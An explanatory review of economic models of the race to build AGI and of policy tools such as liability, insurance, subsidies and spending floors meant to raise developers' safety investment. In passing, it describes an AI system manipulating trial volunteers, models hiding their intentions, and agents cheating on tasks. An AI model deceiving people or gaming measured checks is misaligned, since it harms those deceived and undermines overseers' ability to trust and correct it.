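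The value of arriving first depends on whether the lead lasts. A report by RAND, an American research organisation, examines when a temporary lead in AI lastingly limits a rival's ability to compete, and warns against overreacting to leads that would fade. But companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as capable as people at a wide range of tasks, act on what they believe winning is worth. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), we should assume that the people running this race are basically rational and think that winning it means deciding humanity's fate. Someone who believes this may accept a lot of danger for a small lead.

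### A race between teams that choose how careful to be

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this temptation. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, under these assumptions:

- Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first.
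- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A large *μ* means that skill mostly decides the race, while a small *μ* means that a team can win by cutting corners.

In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's skill, including their own. Suppose one of *n* equally cautious teams reduces its safety by a small amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win. But its AI also becomes more dangerous in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, which costs *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

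*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

If this is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. At this level no team can gain by changing its own choice, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases where teams know their own skill or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
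|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 45% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and less enmity makes it safer. But adding teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. Weak teams then take most of the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With the importance of skill (*μ*) at 4 and enmity (*e*) at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

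Knowing rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous, because teams can tell when cutting corners would help them. A leader who knows that the runner-up is close behind gives up safety to stay ahead. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, showed that this argument against making companies disclose their capabilities depends on the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. When luck also matters, publishing everyone's capabilities can make the race safer, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less.

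Emery and colleagues also consider harm from the losing team's system, which Armstrong and colleagues leave out. The more the loser's precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, because losers tend to be weaker teams that take fewer precautions, and because each team has a reason to rely on the other's precautions instead of taking its own.

### What a month of delay has to achieve

Developers also choose how fast to improve their models. Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, from November 2026, models that choice during the period between automated programming and systems that outperform the best human experts. In the model, three developers each start by using 50% of their computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Their computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling research computing power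 doubles the speed of research, and better models speed it up further. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, and the second half of the progress takes only about three months.

Keeping a model of a given capability in use adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with every step. Safety research lowers both risks. A year of it at the 5% share cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%. The 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed is the AI Futures Project's illustrative figure.

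Delay exposes people to existing models for longer, but under Gan's assumptions the extra time for safety research matters more. At the racing pace, delaying every developer by a month would reduce the cumulative hazard (the monthly danger added up over the whole period) by 0.083, which Gan writes as 8.3% a month. That would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

Each developer has a hurdle, the reduction in hazard that would make it accept one more month of delay:

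hurdle = *Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p*

Here *N* is the number of developers and *r* is the monthly discount rate, the cost of receiving profits later. The contest sensitivity, *k*, measures how much a head start improves a developer's odds of winning the market, and *p* is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize. Gan sets *N* at 3, *r* at 0.25%, *k* at 0.075 and *p* at 0.5, so the hurdle is

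3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%

or about 8.3% a month. With this value of *k*, a one-year lead over two equal rivals raises a developer's chance of winning from a third to 55%.

If one of three developers could arrive a month earlier, its profits would come sooner, which is worth 0.25% of what it expects to earn. Its better odds of winning are worth another 2.5%, so waiting costs it 2.75%. But a developer that waits alone reduces the industry's hazard by only a third as much as if all three waited. The hurdle is therefore three times 2.75%, or 8.25%, and the developer will wait only if a month's delay by all three would reduce the hazard by at least that much.

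If a common rule delays all three companies together, their odds of winning don't change, and they jointly take the whole hazard into account. They would then accept a month of delay for a risk reduction of only 0.25%, about one thirty-third of what a company would require to delay alone.

| Case in Gan's model | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
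|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in the last row nearly stops capability research and makes the period last almost six years. Gan chose it to maximise the companies' combined value, which excludes what the public would lose by waiting and most of what it would lose in a catastrophe. If governments would tolerate only a year's delay, the best common rule would leave a 47% risk.

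Gan also separates the effect of the prize for speed from the effect of counting only part of the hazard. The risk falls to 12% without the prize, and to 33% if the prize remains but each developer counts all the hazard its own research adds. The two causes reinforce each other, because a developer that counts only a third of the hazard it creates gives three times as much relative weight to any gain from speed. The prize's share of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule therefore depends on the order in which Gan removes the two causes. It is 91% if the prize is removed first, 39% if it is removed second, and 65% on average.

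### More safety spending in a race

Gan tests what happens if every developer has to put more of its computing power into safety but remains free to choose its speed.

| Share for safety | Share racing developers choose for capability research | Risk when racing | Risk with coordinated speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

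Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% cuts the risk by about 21 percentage points. The cut would be larger if developers didn't respond to the lower danger by racing faster. From Gan's formulas, the risk would be about 46% if they kept capability research at 50%, so the extra speed adds about 8 points. The rest of the difference from 4.1% arises because an 18-month race leaves too little time for safety research, even at the higher share.

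Better safety research has a similar effect. If each month of research taught developers 25% more, the risk at the original speed would fall from 75% to 63%, but racing developers would then speed up and raise it to 66%. The voluntary accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 doesn't limit speed, so in the model it can lower risk only by improving safety work.

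The model probably exaggerates how much developers would speed up, because it leaves out the revenue that real companies need from customers. With 25% of computing power going to safety and 75% to capability research, none is left to serve those customers.

One developer's restraint also achieves much less than a common rule. If one developer cuts capability research to the coordinated share of 0.06%, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction in risk is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. A milder limit of 10% lowers the risk to 68% if one developer accepts it and to 52% if all three do.

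Publishing capability research could slow the race as much as a rule that applied to every developer. If they all published their findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would share in all the danger its research created. Gan treats this as an ideal case. Real companies publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could use what they publish.

If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, the racing hurdle is only 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under the common rule. The common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The prize explains 44% of the gap on average, so at this level of danger the larger cause is that each developer counts only part of the hazard.

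All of these figures come from an assumed scenario. Gan set *k* by assuming that racing developers would put 50% of their computing power into capability research, not by measuring how much a head start is worth. The 7.5% in the hurdle is therefore the value needed to produce that 50% share. Halving *k* lowers the racing risk from 75% to 49%, and doubling it raises the risk to 81%. No value of *k* produces the 50% share if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months or the starting risk is below about 12%.

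The developers in the model also choose one research share for the whole period and cannot react to each other's progress. Computing power grows at the same rate whatever they do, and the model excludes any danger after the period ends. The direction of the results is therefore more believable than their size. Spending rules help, but less so when every developer can respond by going faster.

### When companies would slow down by themselves

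At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and model why coordination might fail. In their model, two companies make their technology more powerful and more dangerous until they stop for good, and a disaster ends both companies' profits.

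If each company can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because each knows that its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too. If detection is slow, a company that stops falls behind while its rival continues to create danger. When detection is slow enough, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. They will also race forever if each strongly suspects that the other would never stop. Faster detection does not always help at first, because a company with moderate trust in its rival may prefer to wait for proof that the rival has stopped.

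*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can slow down and speed up again. Safety improves at a steady rate, and there is danger only while the leading model is ahead of safety. Suppose safety advances half as fast as a company racing at full speed, and a year of racing raises a company's profits by 30% but lowers its rival's by 25%. If both race, each company's profits grow by a net 5% a year. If both slow to the speed of safety, each gives up half of that growth, or 2.5 percentage points a year. A company that slows while its rival races gives up half of the 30% gain from its own racing, or 15 points.

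If the yearly hazard is constant once models get ahead of safety, these two costs determine what the companies do. When the hazard is below 2.5%, both companies find racing worth the danger and will not keep to a safe pace. Between 2.5% and 15%, they could settle into either racing or a safe pace. Both would prefer the safe pace, but neither gains by slowing down alone. Above 15%, each company does better by slowing down even if its rival races, so they would not both keep racing. Because the companies count only their own lost profits, they may accept a hazard that the public would find intolerable.

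In the middle range, the threat of a renewed race can keep both companies at a safe pace. Secrecy weakens that threat, because a company that hides its progress until release can build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in the companies could help rivals respond sooner. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level only once, so they cannot respond to a rival's restraint with their own, and information about skill only helps them judge how much safety to give up. The developers in Gan's model cannot react to each other either, so voluntary restraint might be more promising than it looks in that model.

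Restraint becomes harder as more companies compete. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, spreading the same total resources over more companies increases the share spent on speed. Above a critical number, companies race even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a company would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

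Whether giving each company more resources makes AGI safer depends on the same critical number of companies. More resources always bring AGI sooner. They can also lower the risk when there are few companies, because each can do more safety work, but they raise it when there are many. A limit on chips could therefore increase the danger in a market with few developers.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about a single company's restraint. In their model, a company that convincingly commits itself to caution leads its rivals to slow down. In Gan's, when one developer slows down slightly, its rivals do the same only if the prize is large compared with the value that companies keep without winning, and they speed up if it is smaller. Nobody has measured which case fits the AI industry.

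*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises a more basic objection to the race argument, that racing does not serve the racer's own interest. It argues that advocates of racing may overestimate the benefits and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If companies came to believe this, they would have less reason to give up safety for speed.

### Safety that customers pay for

Developers already have commercial reasons to prevent many failures. Customers preferred the model OpenAI trained to follow instructions, and they will probably leave a company whose coding assistant deletes their files. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that fierce competition should lead developers to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, and that this work is hard to separate from improving the product. The models of racing between developers largely leave out these commercial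 reasons. In *Racing to the Precipice*, every precaution slows a team down, and in Gan's model, a safer product earns nothing extra from customers.

Companies have a much weaker commercial incentive to prevent rare disasters than to fix common faults. Suppose a company worth $500 billion loses $100 million a year in sales because of a common fault. It has good reason to spend up to that amount on fixing it. Now suppose its models also carry a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $16 trillion catastrophe, on the scale of Covid. The expected harm is $16 billion a year, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $500 million. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only about a thirtieth of what prevention would be worth to society. If it thinks a rival would cause the same disaster anyway, it has a reason to spend even less.

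*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reaches the same conclusion about catastrophic risks and cites a growing number of reports that leading companies have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. Customers soon notice when a model gives unreliable answers, but it would be much harder for them to tell that its developer had rushed those tests.

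## Subsidies, liability, insurance and spending floors

A government that wants developers to spend more on safety can pay part of the bill, charge them for the harm they cause, make them insure against it, or set a legal minimum. All of these can reduce ordinary faults under fairly mild assumptions. Catastrophes are harder to prevent this way, because no developer could pay for the damage and insurers have no past cases to base a price on.

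### Cheaper or dearer computing power

Safety research and capability research both use computing power, so a subsidy for chips pays for both. Jensen and colleagues modelled when such a subsidy makes the outcome safer. In their model, developers compete for a single prize, and each splits the computing power it buys between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, and more safety lowers the chance of a disaster that harms everyone.

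Performance equals a constant times the computing power spent on it, raised to the power *β*. Safety, measured as the odds of avoiding a disaster, grows with the computing power spent on safety, raised to the power *α*, but falls as performance rises, by the power *θ*. A high *θ* means that powerful systems are much harder to make safe, so the safety tax is large. If cheaper chips lead a developer to double both kinds of research, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(*α* − *θβ*). For identical developers, dearer computing power therefore improves safety only if

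*θ* > *α*/*β*

Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and a developer has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster. If *θ* is 2, doubling both kinds of research lowers that chance to about 86%, and a tax on chips would make the developer safer. If *θ* is 0.5, the same doubling raises the chance to about 91%, and a subsidy would make the developer safer. Jensen and colleagues could not prove the condition for the full model, so they checked it by computer at many test values. They think a strong conflict between safety and performance is more likely, but researchers know much less about how safety grows with computing power than about how performance does.

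A government might prefer to subsidise only one developer. If the conflict between safety and performance is strong, helping the weaker of two developers narrows the gap between them and leads both to cut corners, even though it seems fair and keeps the market competitive. Subsidising the leader widens the gap, which lets the leader be more careful. Jensen and colleagues compared these choices for two developers, one twice as productive as the other, with a subsidy that halved the price of computing power. When *θ* was moderately high, subsidising only the leader was safest. When it was higher still, no subsidy was best, though helping the leader was still better than helping the laggard. When *θ* was low and either developer could cause a disaster, helping the laggard could be safer, because a developer that falls far behind takes more risks.

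In the model, a large enough subsidy to a single developer makes disaster almost impossible, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend freely on safety. This assumes that the developer wants only to win. A company that also values more powerful AI for its own sake might spend the subsidy on building it instead. The subsidy would also create a monopoly, and rivals abroad might have subsidies of their own.

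Which developer a government should subsidise depends on why one is more cautious than the other. The finding that a much more safety-conscious developer often deserves the subsidy applies when that developer believes safety is hard to achieve. If it is cautious because it would lose more in a disaster, subsidising its less cautious rival is often better. The cautious developer gives up less safety when it falls behind, while its rival becomes safer once it has a comfortable lead.

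### Tax credits and prizes

The tax credit that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose pays only for safety research, so it does not make capability research cheaper. Taxpayers fund the credit, and much of their money can pay for research that developers would have done anyway. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on safety research, and a 20% credit persuades it to spend $1.1 billion. The government pays $220 million for $100 million of extra research. If the credit covered only spending above the previous year's level, the same increase would cost the government $20 million.

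With a prize, the government pays only when someone produces the result, so it avoids paying for failed or unnecessary work. Weil suggests prizes and subsidies for safety research in *Your AI Breaks It?* because holding developers liable for the harm they cause would not reward research that also protects their rivals' customers. But researchers need money for the work before they win, and the government has to define success in advance. It could do that for a filter that blocks a given share of attacks, but could hardly do it for a method that shows whether a model is hiding its intentions.

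Both instruments can address catastrophic risks, because the government can choose to fund research on them. But neither makes a developer use the results if doing so would add expense or delay.

### Making developers pay for harm

Liability puts the cost of harm on the developer. Under negligence, the main rule available in American law, an injured person has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability makes the developer pay however careful it was. Weil points out that courts already apply this rule to people who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger, and argues that they should apply it to frontier AI. A developer that had to pay for the harm it caused even after following best practice would have a reason to delay a release when best practice was not good enough.

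However, a company can't lose more than it has under either rule. Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. Preventing it is worth $500 million to society. A developer that can lose at most $400 billion has an expected loss of only $40 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. The developer may also gain nothing from making the disaster smaller, because a $1 trillion disaster would still bankrupt it.

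Future of Life Institute's model bill *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (July 2026) would make developers strictly liable for events that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure 500, significantly disrupt critical infrastructure or destroy $1 billion of property. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and exempts the businesses that build products on them. Developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to those businesses. Strict liability would help victims, who could claim compensation without proving a defect in a system they cannot inspect. But strict liability applies only after a catastrophe, so the developer in the example would still expect to lose $40 million.

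To address this problem, Weil proposes charging developers for near misses. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, fails to recruit enough people honestly and manipulates some into taking part. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. Weil would add punitive damages to the ordinary compensation, because the developer released a system willing to deceive people, and a more capable one might have waited for a chance to do something far worse. The developer would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one occurred, since afterwards it might have no money and there might be no court to collect damages.

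How well this works depends on how many near misses occur for each disaster. The table continues the example of a $5 trillion disaster with a 1-in-10,000 chance.

| Near misses for each disaster | Punitive damages needed per near miss | What the developer expects to pay in punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $5 billion | $500 million |
| 10 | $500 billion, but it has only $400 billion | $400 million |
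| 1 | $5 trillion, but it has only $400 billion | $40 million |

With 1,000 near misses, the developer faces the full cost of the risk, and even ten would restore most of the incentive. But 1,000 would not be enough if the risk were human extinction. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, so the damages for each near miss would have to be $80 trillion, or 200 times what the developer owns. Weil accepts that his proposal would not deter the most extreme risks if warnings were rare, and says governments might then have to approve models before release, as they do medicines.

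### Objections to punitive damages

American courts could not easily adopt the proposal. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of it, punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and no court has based them on harm that did not happen. He thinks legislation is the more likely route. Legislation would also let developers know the rule in advance, whereas courts can announce one only when a case reaches them.

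A court would also have to use a much smaller incident to estimate how likely a catastrophe was and how large it would have been. In a commentary published by LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil grants that this is very difficult but replies that every policy for reducing AI risk rests at least implicitly on such an estimate. That is true, but a legislature can set a rough standard for a whole industry, while a court has to name a sum for one defendant, which small errors in the estimate could change by billions.

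Developers might also learn to prevent the near misses without making the disaster less likely. The company in Weil's example could train its system never to mislead trial volunteers but leave it prone to deceive everyone else. Weil would therefore make damages depend on how closely the two risks are linked, with high damages if the best way to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the risk of the large one. A court applying this test would need to know why the model misbehaved, and researchers often cannot tell.

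Ramakrishnan's 2026 law review article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues for negligence over strict liability. His main argument about catastrophes is that a company that would be bankrupted by one still gains from extra care under negligence, because care may persuade a jury that it owes nothing, whereas under strict liability it pays either way. He gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets and three possible safety programmes to prevent a $200 billion disaster. The last two columns of the table below add the cost of each programme to the expected loss from the disaster.

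| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total cost to the developer under strict liability | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $0.4 billion |

Society would do best with the comprehensive programme, but under strict liability the developer picks the basic one. If the courts treated the advanced programme as reasonable care, a developer that adopted it would owe nothing after a disaster. It would choose that programme because it would pay $50 million instead of $60 million. Ramakrishnan is therefore right that negligence can do better than strict liability. But if the courts demanded the comprehensive programme, the developer would do better to stay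 with the basic one than to pay $200 million to escape an expected $50 million of liability. The limit on what a company can lose weakens negligence as well as strict liability.

Liability of any kind can also discourage a developer from looking for dangers. Test results that reveal a risk may later help a plaintiff show that the company knew about it, which can lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying for AI because society relies on developers to discover what their systems might do. He suggests extra damages for companies that fail to investigate or disclose harm, and personal liability for directors who did not hire independent evaluators before a catastrophe. A company that has already caused a ruinous accident might also race towards more powerful AI before the courts reach a verdict, hoping to earn enough to survive.

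Ramakrishnan concludes that governments need to regulate developers before harm occurs. He had earlier argued, with Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung, that liability should mostly fill the gaps until such regulation exists. Weil (2024) disagreed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. He doubts that a regulator can write rules that ensure safety when developers themselves do not know how to achieve it, whereas liability leaves the choice of precautions to the people who know most. This is a good argument for harms that a company could pay for, but a much weaker one for larger harms, because the developer then has the knowledge without the incentive to use it.

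Under a proposal described on Oxford Law Blogs, developers would instead jointly cover any damages that the responsible company could not pay, each in proportion to its riskiness. Each developer would then have a reason to care about its rivals' safety. A formula might estimate riskiness from a company's computing power and AI revenue, much as American regulators use formulas to set banks' deposit insurance premiums. If the formula used only those two measures, a company could lower its share by shrinking but not by taking more care.

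Sharing liability among developers also raises the maximum payout by only a limited amount. Five developers worth $400 billion each could together pay $2 trillion, or 40% of the damages in the example. In a reply to a reader, Weil estimated that shared liability would raise the largest payable sum less than tenfold.

### Insurance as a form of regulation

Insurance can make a developer pay for a risk before anything goes wrong. Suppose the 1-in-10,000 chance of a $5 trillion disaster applies to each year, and the law requires the developer to carry $1 trillion of cover. An insurer that knows the risk would charge at least $100 million a year. Halving the risk would save the developer $50 million a year in premiums, on top of the $20 million reduction in its own expected loss. The total of $70 million is less than the $250 million a year that halving the risk is worth to society, but more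 than three times the developer's incentive without insurance. The law has to require the cover because a company has no reason to insure against losses it would escape through bankruptcy.

Insurance can also make people less careful because someone else pays for the damage, which economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, from December 2025, examines when insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

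Trout starts by looking for reasons why companies take too little care without insurance, because an insurer cannot improve on incentives that already work. Customers already give companies a reason to fix common faults, so there is more to gain from insuring against catastrophes that harm people who aren't customers. Environmental accidents offer some evidence. Companies that could use bankruptcy to avoid paying for damage took less care, and mandatory insurance improved the outcome.

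The second step is to ask whether insurers will make their customers safer. They can do so by leaving part of each loss with the customer, charging more for riskier conduct, inspecting safety practices, refusing cover, or funding research that reduces claims. But insurers have also underpriced cover to win business, failed to cooperate with one another, and encouraged customers to meet requirements without becoming safer or to hide information that might help a plaintiff. The outcome depends on the kind of risk, the kind of customer, and how the insurance market is organised.

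For frontier AI, Trout recommends requiring insurance only from a few major developers, and only for the catastrophic losses that ordinary policies usually exclude. A single specialised insurer would provide it, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). With no competitors, it would not have to cut prices or relax its standards to keep business. A developer could not use an insurer it owned itself, because the money at risk would then never leave the company. Trout also favours making developers liable without proof of fault, which would leave them fewer legal arguments for avoiding blame.

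A shared insurer could also fund safety research that no developer would pay for alone. Suppose a new method costs $100 million to develop and would reduce the expected claims against each of five developers by $40 million. A developer that funded it alone would lose $60 million, but an insurer that covered all five would save $200 million in claims. The insurer could also require developers to use the method as a condition of cover, whereas research rewarded by a prize might go unused.

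Weil also supports compulsory insurance, with a required amount that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could train or release a model only if an insurer sold it a policy it could afford. This would give a more cautious party a say when a company's leaders underestimate the danger. It would also give insurers something close to the power to license models, a large responsibility for an industry that has never paid a claim for an AI catastrophe.

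If the insurer puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million when it is really one in 10,000, the premium is a hundredth of what it should be. A mutual with $100 billion could pay only 2% of the damages from a $5 trillion disaster, and it would have no more reason than the developer to prevent losses beyond what it could pay. No insurer would pay claims after human extinction. Trout's argument applies to accidents, but police would still have to deal with attacks, because people who do harm deliberately do not buy insurance against it.

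### When a weak standard makes products less safe

A government can also impose a spending floor, a legal minimum for safety investment set as an amount or as a share of a company's budget or computing power. Economists have mostly modelled a related rule, a minimum level of safety that companies must invest to reach. Who has to meet the minimum matters a great deal, because one company often develops a general model that another adapts into a product, such as a medical chatbot.

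Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found that a low safety minimum imposed only on the second company can make the final product less safe. In a simple version of their model, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, which the two companies share equally. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it contributes.

| Rule | Model developer contributes | Product company adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Product company's profit |
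|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Model must reach 0.5 and product must reach 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the product company adds 0.25 to whatever it receives. If the developer contributed nothing, the product's safety would reach only 0.25 and both would lose revenue. Once the law requires 0.49, the developer can contribute nothing and know that the product company will make up the difference, which saves the developer 0.0625 in costs and loses it only 0.005 in revenue. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and the largest reduction, about a quarter, comes from a minimum just above 0.375. Laufer and colleagues prove that with costs of this kind, some weak minimum reduces safety however the two companies share the revenue,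 as long as each gets part of it.

Minimum standards for both companies can make the product twice as safe and increase both companies' profits. Each company would like the other to invest more, but neither can rely on the other's promise to do so, because each receives only half the revenue from its own investment. The law makes the promise credible, which could help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

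*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) found no such backfiring under different assumptions. It assumes that one developer supplies a model to several competing product companies, which lose money when the model gives unqualified advice or offends customers. The developer and the companies can both reduce these accidents by collecting more data for safety training. Tsoy attributes the different result to how Laufer and colleagues represent costs, and to their not directly modeling competition between product companies or how those companies negotiate fees.

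The formulas suggest that the costs matter most. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the product company adds a fixed amount of safety, so the total falls when the developer contributes less. In Tsoy's model, each product company aims for a fixed total. If its target is the equivalent of 100 units of safety data, it adds 60 when the developer supplies 40, and 90 when the developer supplies 10. A legal minimum of 80 changes nothing because the product already exceeds it, but a minimum of 120 raises the total to at least 120. The developer also has less reason to cut its contribution, because it negotiates its fees after investing and can charge more for a safer model.

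Which model is closer to reality depends on whether product companies can make up for safety work that the developer leaves out. They probably can for a chatbot that gives bad advice about cancelled bookings, since they have the relevant customer data. They are much less able to correct a misaligned model whose weights they cannot inspect. In that case, regulating only product companies would be risky, and a government could avoid the risk by also setting a minimum for the developer.

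Tsoy also compares other measures. Audits that hold the developer to a minimum never reduce total safety, but a very strict minimum could drive the developer out of the market. Higher fines for accidents increase investment and reduce profits, which might slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies increase both investment and profits at public expense. They work best when given to whichever company is doing the extra safety work. If product companies are already adding their own data, a subsidy to the developer may only lead those companies to add less.

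These results do not extend to catastrophes, because Tsoy's model covers only smaller errors, which become steadily rarer with more training data. The model also assumes perfect enforcement, with fines large enough to make every company comply. A fine for causing a $5 trillion disaster would be subject to the same limit as a damages award.

A spending floor for frontier developers avoids that limit because the penalty applies before any disaster. If a developer had to spend $2 billion on safety and spent only $1 billion, it could pay a $3 billion fine, but obeying would have cost it less. The floor therefore works however large the possible disaster is, and regulators can enforce it without estimating how likely the disaster is. But the government has to decide how much spending is enough, and Gan's model suggests that developers would respond to a higher safety share by racing somewhat faster.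 A developer could also meet the floor by spending a great deal on work that does little for safety.

The instruments can support one another. Insurance depends on liability, because a developer that doesn't have to compensate victims has no need to insure against their claims. A spending floor could apply to dangers that no insurer can cover. The table compares the instruments by who initially pays, though developers may pass some costs on to customers.

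| Instrument | Who pays | Does it reach catastrophic harm? | What the regulator or court must measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing power | Taxpayers | Yes, but it can raise the risk | How fast safety and performance grow with computing power, and who leads |
| Tax credit for safety research | Taxpayers | Yes, if the credit covers the relevant research | Which spending is really for safety |
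| Prize | Taxpayers or donors | Yes, if someone can define the result | Whether the method works |
| Strict liability | The developer | Only up to what it can pay | Who caused the harm, and how much |
| Punitive damages for near misses | The developer | Partly, if near misses are common | The chance and size of a disaster that did not happen |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer, through premiums | Up to the limit of the cover | Whether the cover is adequate, while the insurer estimates the risk |
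| Minimum safety level with audits | Developers and product companies | Yes, if tests can detect the danger | How safe the system is |
| Fines for accidents | The company fined | Only up to what it can pay | Accidents and their causes |
| Spending floor | The developer | Yes, if the money goes to useful work | How much the developer spends on safety |

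## Whether regulators can reward safety and not its appearance

Regulators can reward only what they can measure, and developers may find it cheaper to improve their measured results than to make their systems safer. Current measures are probably good enough to reward progress on faults people have already seen, such as an AI agent cheating on its task, but they are too weak to show that a developer has prevented a catastrophe.

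### Paying for one task out of two

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, modelled jobs in which an employer can measure only some of the work. If teachers' pay depends on test scores, they have a reason to drill pupils for the test and spend less time encouraging curiosity or creative thinking. When tasks compete for a worker's time, a bigger bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the others. If the unmeasured work matters enough, a fixed salary can be better than any bonus.

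The same can happen to a developer's safety team. Suppose the team has 100 researchers. Some of them, *m*, train the model to refuse harmful requests, which the government can test. The others, *u*, look for hidden misalignment, for which the government has no test. Both kinds of work have diminishing returns, and total safety is

√*m* + √*u*

With no reward, the developer values both parts equally and splits the team in half. Now suppose the government pays for the measured part, √*m*, and the payment is worth *r* times what the developer already gains from it. The developer will make (1 + *r*)√*m* + √*u* as large as possible, which it does when

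*m*/*u* = (1 + *r*)²

| Reward, *r* | Researchers on measured task | Researchers on unmeasured task | Measured safety | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 12.6 |

With the largest reward, the government sees measured safety rise by a third while total safety falls by about a tenth.

The reward might also persuade the developer to hire more researchers. At a 90:10 split, it would need 125 researchers to regain its original level of safety, so a reward that enlarged the team by more than a quarter would still improve safety. The problem also shrinks if work on one task helps with the other, for example if tools built for the government's test also reveal hidden misalignment.

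Holmström and Milgrom suggest giving work that is easy to measure to some people, with strong rewards, and the rest to others, with fixed pay. A government could reward developers for filters that block attacks and pay independent researchers a salary to look for hidden misalignment. Those researchers would need access to the developers' models.

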